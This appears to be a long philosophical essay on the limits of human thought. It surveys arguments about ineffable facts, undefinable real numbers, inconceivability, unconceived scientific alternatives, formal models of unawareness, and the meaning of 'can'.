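But she might not understand consciousness at the end. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 by imagining a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room following English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside think a native speaker wrote his replies, but he doesn't understand them. Some critics answer that the whole system of man, instructions and paper understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the man still doesn't understand it.

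The argument also proves too much. A patient ten-year-old can follow an instruction such as "if you see a 1, write a 0 and move one square to the left". With unlimited time and paper, he could simulate a physicist deriving a result in quantum field theory by following such instructions. If this counts as being able to understand quantum field theory, then almost everyone can understand everything, and the claim that no thought is beyond us is very weak.

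Deutsch stresses that a universal computer explains nothing until it runs a suitable program, so he does not rest his case on pencil and paper. The universality he needs has to belong to the way people create explanations, and the brain's being a universal computer does not guarantee it. The chess program that discards every queen sacrifice will never find one, even if it runs on a universal computer. Someone could install a better program on that computer, but a person cannot install a new program in her own neurons and has to learn with the methods she has.

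Deutsch argues that those methods are universal because small improvements to a system sometimes remove its limits altogether. Roman numerals become unmanageable for very large numbers, but ten digits and a rule about their positions are enough to write any whole number. He thinks that people's ability to explain things made a similar jump, which would account for how a species that evolved on the savannah came to explain quasars. The comparison is suggestive, but we can prove that decimal notation covers every whole number because we have a separate account of what the whole numbers are. Nobody has such an account of all possible explanations, so we can't check in the same way whether people could reach them all.

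The proviso about time and memory also needs care. Hofweber's example is the distance between every pair of grains of sand on earth. With about 10²⁴ grains, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ pairs, and stating one distance every second would take about 10³⁰ times the present age of the universe. No human will ever have the complete thought, although each part of it is easy. Hofweber calls such a fact de facto ineffable and sets it aside, because anyone with enough time and memory could state it.

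That is reasonable for a fact that is only a long list. But to see why something is true, a person usually has to keep several ideas in mind at once, and storing them on paper does not do this for them. People often get round this by treating several ideas as one, as an experienced chess player sees a castled king where a beginner sees five separate pieces. Nobody knows whether every explanation can be made manageable in this way. If some cannot, more paper will not help, and the person will need a mind that can hold more ideas at once. "Given enough memory" would then mean "given a different mind", and nobody disputes that a different mind might understand more.

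### What "every fact" covers

Hofweber's own argument that we can express every fact depends on the meaning of words such as "something" and "everything", not on how minds work. If a girl wants a unicorn, it follows that she wants something. But there are no unicorns, so "something" here cannot mean that there is an object in the world that she wants. Hofweber says that such words have two readings. On the first, they are about whatever objects exist, and on the second, they sum up sentences in the speaker's own language. On the second reading, "she wants something" amounts to "she wants a unicorn, or she wants a pony, or she wants a sandwich", and so on for everything the speaker's language allows in that position.

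"People can express every fact" might also have either reading. Most philosophers think that a clause such as "that snow is white" refers to a fact or a proposition. If so, "every fact" covers all facts, whether or not anyone can express them. Hofweber has argued that these clauses specify what someone says or believes without referring to anything. In that case, "every fact" has the second reading, and the sentence amounts to a very long conjunction: people can express that snow is white, and people can express that Greece had an economic crisis, and so on for every such clause in our language. Each part is true, since we express that snow is white just by saying so. It follows that people can express every fact.

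Hofweber admits that this may look like "a cheap trick". He leaves open what the clauses do, and thinks that if the usual answer is right, we have good reason to believe in ineffable facts.

The main objection is that speakers of a very poor language could use the same argument. Hofweber himself describes imaginary creatures who have words only for the integers and for addition, subtraction and multiplication. Their calculations with integers always give integers, so they never come across one half, and it seems obvious to them that integers are all the numbers there are. He uses the creatures to explain why ineffable facts, if there are any, would be so well hidden from us. But if we added the word "every" to their language, with his second meaning, they could truly say, "We can express every fact about numbers," even though they could not express the fact that one half is less than one.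 The same kind of sentence would be true when we said it, whether or not we are like these creatures, so we cannot use it to find out if we are.

Hofweber could reply that we can say what the creatures are missing only because our language is richer than theirs. We have no richer language in which to say what we are missing, and in our own language "there are facts we cannot express" is false. But a believer in closure can avoid that sentence and say instead that there could be a language richer than English in the way that English is richer than the language of the integers. Hofweber's account of "every" does not rule this out.

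### Numbers without definitions

One of the reasons Hofweber gives for believing in ineffable facts is a counting argument. Every sentence is a finite string of letters and other symbols, so we could in principle list them all, shortest first. Mathematicians call a collection countable if a list can include all its members. Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers, which include every endless decimal, are not countable. Given any list of them, we can write a decimal that differs from the first number in its first digit, from the second number in its second digit, and so on, so it is not on the list.

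There are more real numbers than sentences, so it seems that we could never single out some of those numbers, and that there are thoughts about them that no one could have. Words such as "this" and "that" let us use one sentence to express many facts, but Hofweber doubts that they help much here, since nobody can point at a real number.

Hamkins, Linetsky and Reitz (2011), in *Pointwise Definable Models of Set Theory*, call this the "math-tea argument" because one might hear it over tea among mathematicians. They show that it fails as usually stated, though it does work for a fixed and limited vocabulary. If a definition may mention only addition, multiplication, order, zero and one, we can define the square root of 2 but not π. If we add the sine function, we can define π too. In this form, the argument shows that some numbers can't be defined in a particular vocabulary, but some of those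 can be defined in a larger one.

To get a stronger conclusion, we have to allow definitions in the full language of set theory, which can express almost all of mathematics. We would then match each definition with the number it defines, list those numbers, and use Cantor's method to find a number not on the list. But set theory has no formula that means "this definition defines this object".

Hamkins (2022) explains why we cannot express in set theory which definitions define which objects, in *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory has a pointwise-definable end extension*. We can attach any mathematical sentence, such as "there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two", to a description of the empty set: "the set that has no members, and there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two". This defines the empty set if the sentence about primes is true,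 and nothing if it is false. So if we could express in set theory which definitions define which objects, we could also express which of its sentences are true, and the logician Alfred Tarski proved that we cannot do that.

Hamkins and colleagues show that the conclusion can be false, so a cleverer argument would not get round this obstacle. A model of set theory is a collection of objects that satisfies all the axioms. If the standard axioms are consistent, some models are "pointwise definable", meaning every object in them, including every real number, has its own definition. The logician John Myhill had already noticed this in 1952 and called the counting argument fallacious.

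To build such a model, they start with one in which a definable rule puts all the sets in order, and remove every object that has no definition. Whenever the axioms require an object of some kind, the first such object in the order has a definition, so it is still there. What remains therefore satisfies the axioms. It has only countably many objects when seen from outside, because there are only countably many definitions. Cantor's theorem still holds inside the model. The real numbers are uncountable there in the sense that the model contains no list of them all, since that list exists only outside it.

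This does not prove that every real number has a definition. Someone who believes in a single true universe of sets can say that it is much larger than these models and contains numbers that nobody can define. But she cannot prove this from the standard axioms by counting alone. According to Hamkins and colleagues, the counting argument establishes only that a model contains undefinable real numbers if it has a map from its definable real numbers to their definitions.

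Suppose we add a new term to set theory that means "defines, in the old language", with suitable axioms. We can now list the numbers that have definitions in the old language and use Cantor's method to produce one that does not. But this procedure defines that number in the new language. We can repeat this with a third language and a fourth, and each time we find a number that has no definition in the previous language, but never one that cannot be defined at all.

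Even if some real numbers have no definition in any language we could use, we would lack only names for them, which is much less than McGinn claims we lack about consciousness. We already know what a real number is, and a being who could single out one of the missing numbers could tell us its name, as in Hofweber's example of faraway objects. It could not give us names for all of them, because we would run out of names, but it could give us a name for any particular one. Similarly, people will only ever think of finitely many whole numbers individually, so there are some that no one will ever think of, although anyone with enough time could count to them.

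## The view that missing thoughts are mostly thoughts not yet had

Many ideas may be missing only because no one has got round to them yet, just as there are whole numbers that nobody has counted to. John Stuart Mill argued in the nineteenth century that people who call something inconceivable are usually reporting a habit of thought. More recently, the philosopher of science P. Kyle Stanford has collected cases in which whole scientific communities overlooked theories that their successors came to accept. Economists and logicians have found it surprisingly hard to define exactly what it is not to have thought of something.

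### Habit and the inconceivable

Mill and William Whewell, a Cambridge polymath who wrote histories of the sciences, disagreed about how people know that three and two make five, or that two straight lines cannot enclose a space. Whewell thought experience could not explain this knowledge. He said people see that such things must be true because they cannot conceive the opposite: "We cannot, by any freak of thought, imagine Three and Two to make Seven."

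In *A System of Logic* (1843), Mill answered that what people can conceive is "very much an affair of accident". Someone who has always met two things together finds it increasingly hard to think of them apart, and may eventually be unable to. Mill's best-known example is the antipodes, the lands on the far side of the earth. Educated people once refused to believe that anyone lived there, because they could not conceive "the force of gravity acting upwards instead of downwards". Likewise, the followers of Descartes rejected Newton's theory of gravitation because they could not conceive how a body could act where it was not.

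Herbert Spencer, in the second volume of *The Principles of Psychology* (1872), defended inconceivability as a test of truth. He complained that people say "inconceivable" when they mean "incredible". In his strict sense, a proposition is inconceivable, or "unthinkable", if its subject and predicate "offer an insurmountable resistance to union in thought". People in his day could not believe that a cannonball fired from England would reach America, but they could picture it. Nobody can picture a triangle with one side as long as the other two together, because the triangle flattens into a line.

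By this standard the antipodes are a poor example, and Mill admitted it. In a later edition he wrote that they "were not unimaginable, but they were unbelievable". People could easily picture men standing on the underside of the earth, but they were sure the men would fall off. So Mill's most famous case does not show anyone gaining a thought that had been impossible for them.

Spencer did not accept the example of gravitation either. He said that scientists had not learned to conceive of one body pulling another across empty space, but had merely "given up attempting to conceive how gravitation results". If he was right, physicists were using Newton's law without understanding it, much as physicists now use quantum mechanics.

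Whewell himself gave Mill better evidence. Chemists had only recently established that elements combine in fixed proportions, so that water always contains about eight times as much oxygen as hydrogen by weight. Whewell asked how anyone could conceive of elements combining "otherwise than as definite in kind and quality". Yet the French chemist Claude-Louis Berthollet had argued a few decades earlier that the proportions could vary. Mill thought that Whewell had lived with the law for so long that he could no longer imagine it being false. He concluded that a scientific education can leave a person unable to conceive what an uneducated person conceives easily.

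Whewell answered that he had meant only that some chemists might in future see the law as necessary, not that they already could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell*, he held that the mind itself supplies the basic ideas of each science, such as space in geometry and cause in mechanics, but that these ideas become clear only as the science advances. A beginner in geometry may therefore see nothing absurd in two straight lines enclosing a space. Whewell's test is whether someone with clear ideas could conceive it distinctly. This protects him from Mill's examples, but it also means that whenever someone does conceive the opposite of a supposed necessary truth, he can say that her ideas are not clear enough yet, and he gives no independent way to check.

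Spencer protected his test by restricting it to simple propositions. We can see at a glance that one line is longer than another lying next to it, but to compare a straight line with a bent one we have to straighten the bent one first. Pythagoras's theorem also takes a chain of steps. Spencer thought that people who went wrong had applied the test to something too complicated or used it carelessly, like a boy who keeps adding 35 and 9 and getting 46. He said it had never failed for the simplest truths about number, space and time.

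Even the axiom that two straight lines cannot enclose a space does not hold everywhere. In Einstein's general theory of relativity, light follows the straightest path available through curved space-time, and astronomers have photographed quasars whose light reaches us around both sides of a galaxy in between. The two paths separate and meet again, so they enclose a space. Spencer could reply that these paths are not straight in his sense, and that we still cannot picture two straight lines enclosing a space. Perhaps we cannot, but that is a fact about how we picture space, not about space itself. Mill also believed the axiom, on the basis of experience, and was wrong to think it held everywhere. But he was right that our inability to conceive of its opposite did not guarantee that it was true.

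Spencer thought the test should work because the experience of countless generations had shaped our nerves until some of them were "incapable of acting in any other ways". On his view, if we find the denial of an axiom inconceivable, all our ancestors' experience counts against that denial. Mill had answered an earlier version of the argument by asking why anyone should consult the feeling when they could consult the experience. He added that uniform experience can mislead, as it did when Europeans had seen only white swans and concluded that all swans were white.

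If Spencer was right about the nerves, though, habit cannot fully explain what people find unthinkable, because they cannot unlearn a structure they were born with. Fodor also started from inborn structure, but he expected it to make people miss some truths. His conclusion seems more reasonable than Spencer's, because our ancestors experienced only a small part of the world. Mill showed that people often mistake a habit for a limit, but he did not show that they have no limits.

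### Theories that nobody had thought of

Mill's examples are ideas that people had encountered and rejected, but other ideas never come up. In *Exceeding Our Grasp*, Stanford (2006) calls these unconceived alternatives and bases an argument about science on them.

Scientists often support a theory about things they cannot observe by ruling out its rivals. A detective reasons the same way when she clears three of her four suspects and arrests the fourth, and her reasoning fails if there was a fifth she never thought of. In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006), Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of the time supported well and that later scientists accepted. He infers that today's scientists are probably overlooking such theories too, and that we should not believe our best theories' claims about the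 unobservable parts of nature.

One of his cases is pangenesis, the theory of heredity that Darwin published in 1868. Darwin supposed that every part of the body throws off tiny particles, which he called gemmules. The gemmules collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring, where each helps to form a part like the one it came from. A girl would have her father's nose because particles from his nose went into making hers. Darwin also used the theory to explain how a newt regrows a lost leg and how the effects of using a muscle could pass to the next generation, as he believed they did.

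Another possibility was that the father's nose might contribute nothing to the daughter's. Both might grow from the same hereditary material, passed down the family, and so be alike in the way that two prints from one negative are. This is roughly what biologists now believe, and nothing Darwin knew in 1868 ruled it out. Stanford claims that the idea had not occurred to Darwin, rather than that he had considered and rejected it. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton later developed a theory along these lines, but Darwin failed to understand the idea even when Galton put it to him.

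Some evidence points the other way. George Romanes, a younger naturalist who did experiments on heredity under Darwin's guidance, said that when they discussed the matter in 1874, Darwin had the continuity of the hereditary material in mind as a possible alternative and wanted to exclude it by experiment. But Romanes wrote this about twenty years later, when the German biologist August Weismann had made the idea famous and Romanes was keen to show that British Darwinians had got there early. And even if he remembered the conversations accurately, we can't infer from them whether Darwin had thought of the idea six years earlier.

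Darwin had spent years thinking of heredity as something the parent's body does, and he probably took Galton's proposal as a variation on that. His failure to understand it is no sign that he was incapable of doing so, since schoolchildren now understand the idea.

Weismann in turn accepted that hereditary material passes unbroken down the generations, but he too missed a possibility. An embryo's cells become skin, bone and nerve, and he believed that the material splits up as the embryo grows, so that each kind of cell gets a different portion. Stanford argues that Weismann believed this only because he could think of no other way for the cells to become different. In fact, nearly every cell keeps a full set of genes, and different kinds of cell use different genes. Weismann had thought of the material as a stock that the body uses up, rather than as instructions that cells can use repeatedly.

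Stanford's argument depends on theories that were conceivable but unconceived at the time. He knows that Darwin missed an alternative because other people thought of it later. If no human could conceive of a theory, no historian could point to it and no scientific community could have accepted it. So Stanford can set aside Fodor's limits and rely only on the fact that clever people overlook things.

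For the same reason, his cases are weak evidence against such limits. A history of ideas that people eventually had includes only the missing ideas that turned up, so we can't conclude from it that missing ideas generally do. The cases do show that an idea can be well within human reach even while the best people in a field fail to think of it for decades.

Philosophers who believe that our best theories are at least roughly true have raised several objections to Stanford. Anjan Chakravartty (2008) argues that we can believe some parts of a theory without believing the rest. Darwin, for instance, was right that parents pass on something material that affects how their children turn out, but wrong about where it comes from. If we believe only the best-supported parts of a theory, we may not have to give them up when an unconceived alternative replaces it.

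Stanford answers that people pick out the good parts with hindsight. Nineteenth-century physicists were as sure of the ether, the supposed medium of light waves, as of anything else in their theory of light, but later physicists discarded it. Advice to believe only the lasting parts is useless to someone who cannot tell which parts will last. This answer works well against anyone who sorts the parts of old theories by comparing them with new ones. It works less well where scientists can manipulate a thing and detect it in several independent ways, because they can then say in advance which parts they trust most.

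Michael Devitt and others reply that scientists should overlook less now because science has improved. There are far more scientists than in 1868, and they have better methods and instruments. Stanford responded in a later paper that the growth of science has also made it more cautious. Young researchers now need grants, posts and the approval of reviewers, which are easier to get for work that builds on accepted theories. He may be right that unorthodox theories have become harder to pursue, but a grant committee can stop a biologist from working on an idea more easily than it can stop her from having one. His reply therefore explains neglected alternatives better than unconceived ones.

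Darwin called pangenesis a "provisional hypothesis", so the episode is better evidence that a great scientist missed an alternative than that scientists were confident of something false.

### A model with no room for unawareness

Economists became interested in missing thoughts because people sign contracts without foreseeing everything that could go wrong. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a man building a house who doesn't foresee that city regulations will forbid his driveway where he wants it. The economist Oliver Hart had made this mistake with his own house. The man doesn't know about the restriction, but it would be absurd to say he knows that he doesn't know, as he does about whether it will rain on Friday. He is unaware of the possibility, meaning that he doesn't have it in mind.

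The usual model of knowledge starts with a set Ω of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. An event is a set of states, so rain on Friday is the set of all states in which it rains on Friday. For any event E, K(E) is the set of states in which the man knows E, and U(E) is the set in which he is unaware of it. The sign ¬ means "all the other states", so ¬K(E) is the set of states in which he does not know E. The sign ⊆ means that every state in the first set is also in the second, and ∅ is the set with no states.

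Dekel and colleagues impose three conditions:

- Plausibility: someone who is unaware of an event does not know it, and does not know that he does not know it. So U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E), and U(E) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(E)).
- KU introspection: nobody ever knows that he is unaware of some particular event. So K(U(E)) = ∅.
- AU introspection: someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware that he is unaware of it. So U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

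The usual model adds a further condition, necessitation, by which people know whatever is true in every state. In symbols, K(Ω) = Ω. All four conditions look harmless, but together they imply that nobody is ever unaware of anything:

1. By AU introspection, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
2. U(E) is itself an event, so plausibility applies to it: U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))).
3. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of Ω.
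4. Put this into line 2 and combine it with line 1, and the result is U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω).
5. By necessitation, K(Ω) is the whole of Ω, so ¬K(Ω) is empty. Therefore U(E) is empty as well.

In the driveway example, the argument starts from the fact that the man does not know, in any state, that he is unaware of the regulation. He knows everything that is true in every state, so he must know this fact. But he has never thought of the regulation, so he cannot know this or anything else about it.

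Dropping necessitation does not help much. If we require only that anyone who knows one event also knows any event it guarantees, then someone who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues show that if we instead require only that people know the trivial truths about things they are aware of, such as that if it rains then it rains, then someone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything, and again knows nothing.

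Before this result, some economists had hoped to capture unawareness by allowing people not to know what they do not know. Dekel and colleagues test the idea on a Sherlock Holmes story of their own. If a man breaks in, the dog barks, and Watson knows there was a man. If a dog breaks in, the cat howls, and Watson knows there was a dog. On a quiet night there was no intruder, but Watson fails to see what the silence means and still considers all three states possible. He then does not know that a man broke in, does not know that he does not know it, and so on indefinitely. This looks like unawareness of the man, but under the same definition Watson is aware of the event of his being unaware of the man. He would have thought of his own failure to think of the man without ever having thought of the man.

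The trouble comes partly from treating a statement as only the set of states in which it is true. "Either it will rain or it won't" and "either the regulations forbid the driveway or they don't" are both true in every state, so they count as the same statement in the model. If the man knows the first, he knows the second, although the second contains an idea he has never had. Dekel and colleagues also blame the use of one set of states for both the modeller's descriptions of how the world might be and the man's. The man's descriptions should leave out the regulation, so that statements about it are neither true nor false in the states he considers.

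The theorem is about possibilities that people have failed to foresee. If "unaware" meant only "not thinking about it at the moment", the first condition would be false, because a woman can know her mother's birthday all year and rarely think about it. "Unaware" also doesn't mean being unable to say what something is. Dekel and colleagues imagine a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of the possibility of AIDS. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known at once that she didn't know.

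### Awareness sets and how they grow

Logicians already had a way around the problem. In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985; full version 1988), Fagin and Halpern proposed that a person must be aware of a concept to have beliefs about it. Their model lists the sentences each person is aware of in each possible world. She knows a sentence implicitly if it is true in every world she considers possible, and explicitly if it is also on her list.

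The man with the driveway implicitly knows that "Either the regulations forbid the driveway or they don't", because it is true in every world. But his list contains nothing about the regulations, so he does not know it explicitly. The sentence about rain is true in exactly the same worlds, and he knows it explicitly because it is on his list. Necessitation therefore fails for explicit knowledge, and line 5 of the proof no longer follows.

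The modeller still has to choose the lists carefully. If the man's list included "I don't know that the regulations forbid the driveway" but left out "the regulations forbid the driveway", he could know explicitly that he did not know about a regulation he had never thought of. A simple way to prevent this is to choose some basic sentences and list every sentence that can be built from them, and nothing else.

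Such a list doesn't record why a sentence is missing, so it shows little about what a mind can think. "Parent and child grow from the same material" would be missing from Darwin's list in 1868 and "electrons have negative charge" would be missing from a dog's, and the two gaps would look the same. Fagin and Halpern left open what awareness is. Their logic works equally well if it means familiarity with the ideas in a sentence, the ability to work out whether the sentence is true, or the ability to do so within a certain time. A gap might mean that someone lacks a concept on the first reading, but only that she needed another ten minutes on the last.

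Models of this sort describe a person from outside. Belardinelli and Schipper (2023) explain in *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* that another family of models, due to Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, better shows how things look to the person herself. Instead of one set of states, these models have several, some with a richer vocabulary than others, and she reasons within a set whose vocabulary she has. The man planning his house would use states that describe the weather, the builder and the price, and he would not notice anything missing from them.

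People can nevertheless suspect that they have overlooked something without knowing what. To allow for this, *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009) attaches a language to each possible world, and the languages can differ. A scientist can then consider it possible that her vocabulary covers everything, and also possible that it leaves something out. Stanford recommends a similar attitude. He cannot tell today's biologists which theory they have missed, but he thinks they have good reason to believe there is one.

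None of these models yet describes anyone having a new idea. To describe that, logicians add actions that change the model, such as observing something, drawing a conclusion, or becoming aware of a sentence that was not on the list before. Economists have also asked how a person's expectations should change. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that when people become aware of new possibilities, they should keep the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose the man thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that his house will be ready by June and a 25 per cent chance that it will be late. Then he hears about the driveway regulation, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the city will stop the work altogether. He should still divide the remaining 80 per cent three to one, which makes 60 per cent for June and 20 per cent for late. The rule doesn't determine how likely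 the new possibility is, and he can't apply it until he hears of that possibility.

With actions in the model, one can at least state the difference between Darwin and the dog. A thought is merely not yet had if some sequence of the available actions would add it to the person's list, and closed to her if no sequence would. One can also separate the actions she performs alone from those that need someone else, and so describe a person who could learn an idea from Galton but would never come up with it herself. But the modeller decides which actions are available, and the logic allows him to include one that makes the dog aware of any sentence, so that it could think about electrons after a single step.

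## The view that "cannot" depends on what is held fixed

In ordinary conversation, as in the logicians' models, what a person "can" do may depend on what the speaker takes for granted. Lewis (1976) proposed in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* that to say something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and that context determines which facts.

Lewis's example is speaking Finnish. An ape cannot speak it, because its larynx and nervous system are unsuitable. Lewis's own were suitable, so he could speak Finnish relative to those facts about his body. But he had no training in the language, and relative to that fact as well, he could not speak it. Both statements about Lewis are true, because each is relative to a different set of unstated facts.

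Following work by Angelika Kratzer from 1977, linguists usually explain the idea using possible worlds, which are much like the states in the economists' models. "She can do it" is true if she does it in at least one of the worlds that agree with ours on the facts we hold fixed, and "She cannot do it" is true if she does it in none of them.

A woman has spent four minutes on the candle problem without success. She has the concepts of a box, a tack and a shelf, and nothing about those concepts keeps her from putting them together, so relative to her concepts, she can think of the solution. But if we also hold fixed that she is thinking of the box as the thing the tacks came in, and that this makes other uses very hard to notice, then perhaps she cannot think of it, at least for the moment. This allows a more charitable reading of the textbook definition of functional fixedness, on which people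 "cannot perceive" a new use for an object. The definition may mean that they cannot perceive it while their state of mind is held fixed.

Philosophers distinguish a general ability, which is what a person can do as a rule, from a specific ability, which is what she can do here and now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player, who has the specific ability to serve when she is at the service line with a ball and a racquet, but only the general ability when she is miles from any court without a racquet. The candle solver likewise seems to have a general ability to think of new uses for a box and to lack the specific one. Unlike a missing racquet, though, whatever she lacks is not visible, and often the only evidence that she lacks anything is that she has not solved the problem.

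### Which facts count

If any fact may be held fixed, one can prove that people can only do what they actually do. For example, Lewis was not going to vote Republican in the next election. A fatalist could argue that he was unable to, because it was already true in 1548 that he would not do so 428 years later, and his voting Republican was incompatible with that fact. Lewis answers that the fact about 1548 is really a fact about the future. People ignore such facts when they say what someone can do.

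Psychologists could make the same mistake. If we say that the idea of the shelf was never active in the solver's mind during the eight minutes, we say only that she did not think of it. It is trivially true that she could not have thought of it if we hold that fact fixed. But if we say that after four minutes she was strongly inclined to see the box as a container, we describe a state that might explain why she did not think of the shelf in the next four. To support this kind of "cannot", a psychologist needs evidence of that state other than the solver's failure to think of the shelf.

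Even a genuine fact about the solver's state does not rule out the idea on its own. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, points out that Lewis's examples fail if "compatible" means free of contradiction. A man who has never had a Finnish lesson could speak fluent Finnish without contradiction, and so could an ape. We think neither will happen because of what we know about larynxes and how people learn languages. So we have to hold fixed some general laws as well as particular facts. Nobody knows a law for working out which thoughts can follow a given state of mind, so the claim that the solver's state ruled out the idea is partly guesswork.

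Another philosopher, James Van Cleve, complained that Lewis's account gives no answer to whether a man menaced by a crocodile can escape, only that he can relative to some facts and cannot relative to others. But the man has reason to care about some facts more than others. He wants to know whether he can escape given how fast he runs and how far away the nearest tree is, and that question has an answer. People who ask what someone can think also have purposes that make some facts matter more. A teacher deciding whether to give a pupil ten more minutes wants to know what the pupil might think of with the concepts he has now, while a teacher planning next year's lessons doesn't have to hold those concepts fixed.

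Part of the dispute about closure comes from holding different things fixed. McGinn holds fixed how humans form concepts, while Vlerick lets people add notation, instruments and colleagues. To that extent they are answering different questions. But even if they agreed to hold only human biology fixed and allow every aid humans could build, they would probably still disagree about whether people could understand consciousness, which would then be a question of fact.

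In notes that came to light after his death, Lewis suggested a different account, which Garrett also discusses. On this account, a person can do something if there are no obstacles to her doing it. An obstacle is something that would cause her to fail and "wouldn't go away if things were just a little different." This separates the candle solver from the dog fairly well. If an empty box on the table would have been enough for her to see the solution, her fixation was not an obstacle, but no small change would let the dog think about electrons. Garrett objects that the account misses some ordinary inabilities, since nobody can sit and stand at the same time, yet nothing causes people to fail at it. It is also unclear how to measure the size of a change to someone's mind.

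### One success and many failures

If the solver thinks of the shelf in the sixth minute, then she could think of it, whichever facts we hold fixed, because having the thought was compatible with every fact about her and the room at that moment. If she fails, we know only that she did not have the thought in one of the situations that the facts allow. "She cannot think of it" is a claim about all of those situations, covering every amount of time, every arrangement of the objects and every train of thought open to someone with her concepts.

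The more we allow to vary, the more possibilities a "cannot" claim has to rule out. An experimenter might collect good evidence that people like her cannot think of the shelf within eight minutes when the box is full of tacks. Evidence that they cannot think of it at all would be much harder to get.

The philosopher Anthony Kenny objected in the 1970s that a success can also be misleading evidence of ability, because it may be luck. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in his life, but we would not conclude that he is able to hit it. Kenny also considered someone drawing from a face-down pack of cards. He can certainly draw a card that is either red or black, but he cannot draw a red one on request, nor a black one. This is impossible on the standard account, because in every possible world where he draws a card that is red or black, it has one of those colours, so there must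 be a colour he can draw.

Alfred Mele deals with luck by distinguishing two kinds of ability. Anyone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll it, to use the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example. An intentional ability requires some control over the result, which a person rolling a fair die does not have.

Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, uses a definition of ability that requires control. The logic describes people who each choose an action at the same time. A group is able to ensure an outcome if its members have a joint action that produces the outcome whatever everyone else does. It is unable to ensure the outcome if, whatever its members do, the others could act so that the outcome does not occur. Wang defines inability as the negation of ability, so the new symbol for inability makes it easier to see what follows from an inability but does not let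 the logic express anything new.

If a group cannot ensure a result, no member can ensure it alone. But two people may be able to open a vault together that neither could open alone, so proof that no scientist could produce a certain theory alone would not rule out scientists producing it together.

The card player also fits this logic, if we treat the shuffled pack as the other player. He can ensure that the card is red or black without being able to ensure either colour. People are often in this position with their own ideas. A woman listing uses for a box can be fairly sure that some use will occur to her, but she cannot choose which one. The logic does not cover the candle solver's difficulty, though. Wang notes that it leaves out people who are unaware of an action they could take, so a chess player who has a winning move counts as able to win even if she has never thought of that move.

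Luck matters less in judging whether someone can think a thought than in judging whether she can hit a target with a dart. Suppose the solver thinks of the shelf only because a fly lands on the box. This is weak evidence that she can regularly generate such thoughts, and no reason to expect her to do well on the next puzzle. But she has had the thought, which refutes the claim that it was out of her reach.

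### What she would do if she tried

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, develop the point about luck with the example of a child, Susie, who wants to take her parent's turn at a crucial moment in a game of darts. She says she can hit the bullseye on this throw, although she hardly ever hits the board. Nothing about her body or the room rules out a bullseye, so her claim is clearly true on the standard account, though intuitively it isn't.

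A defender of the standard account could count only worlds in which nothing abnormal happens, but would then have to explain why Susie can utter "The world is everything that is the case", the opening sentence of Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*. A small child saying that would be at least as abnormal as her hitting a bullseye. The defender would need a sense of "abnormal" that covers the bullseye but not the sentence, and Mandelkern and colleagues see no natural way to define one.

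An older account, which goes back to Hume, handles both cases. On this view, a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. Susie would succeed if she tried to utter the sentence, so she can utter it. It is not clear that she would hit the bullseye if she tried, so it is not clear that she can.

However, some people cannot try. A man terrified of spiders might easily pick one up if he tried, yet be unable to bring himself to try. Trying makes other people do worse, like a nervous dancer who flails as soon as she thinks about dancing.

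Mandelkern and colleagues therefore revise the account. Someone can do a thing if some action is practically available to her and she would do the thing if she tried to do that action. The nervous dancer may be able to dance by trying to follow the music. Whether an action counts as available depends partly on whether the person knows that it is a way of doing what she is aiming to do. For example, a burglar in front of a safe can press any six digits, and one sequence would open the door. He can open the safe in an objective sense, but not in a more subjective sense, because he does not know which sequence to press.

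The person trying to solve the candle problem is in the same position as the burglar. She can easily empty the box and tack it to the wall, so objectively she can fix the candle to the wall. She does not know that this would work, so subjectively she cannot. This distinction applies to what she can do with the box, and we still need to know whether she can have the thought of using it this way.

### Trying to think a thought

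Hume's version of the account fails when applied to thoughts. To try to think that the box could be a shelf, the solver must have in mind what she is trying to think, and then she has already thought it. So anyone who tried to think any thought would succeed. Even a dog that tried to think about the charge of electrons would succeed, because it would need the concept of an electron even to try. The account therefore implies that dogs can think about electrons, so it cannot identify the limits of thought.

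Plato raised a similar puzzle in the *Meno*. Meno asks how Socrates can look for virtue when he does not know what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which nobody can look for what he knows, because he already has it, or for what he does not know, because he does not know what to look for. Plato's answer was that the soul knew everything before birth and only has to be reminded. An answer that assumes less is that people can look for a thing under a description. A detective can look for whoever shot the butler without having anyone in mind, and check each suspect against what she knows of the crime. Similarly, the candle solver looks for a way to fix the candle so that no wax drips onto the table, and can recognise a solution when she thinks of one.

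Mele has examined what people do on purpose when they try to remember or think of something. Someone who has to name seven animals beginning with "g" can deliberately picture a walk round the zoo, or run through the letters that might come next. If she then thinks of a gorilla, she has thought of an animal beginning with "g", as she set out to do. But she did not set out to think of a gorilla in particular, because that would have required already thinking of one.

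So we might replace "if she tried to think the thought" with "if she tried to solve the problem". The question then makes sense for the candle problem, but the answer is discouraging, because the solver did try for eight minutes and failed. The revision by Mandelkern and colleagues is more helpful, because there may have been something else she could have tried. If she had listed everything that each object on the table might be used for, she might well have thought of the shelf. She knew how to make a list, and she could have begun without already having the idea. But their account also seems to require her to have known that making a list was a way of solving the problem, not just a way of looking for a solution, and it is less clear that she knew this.

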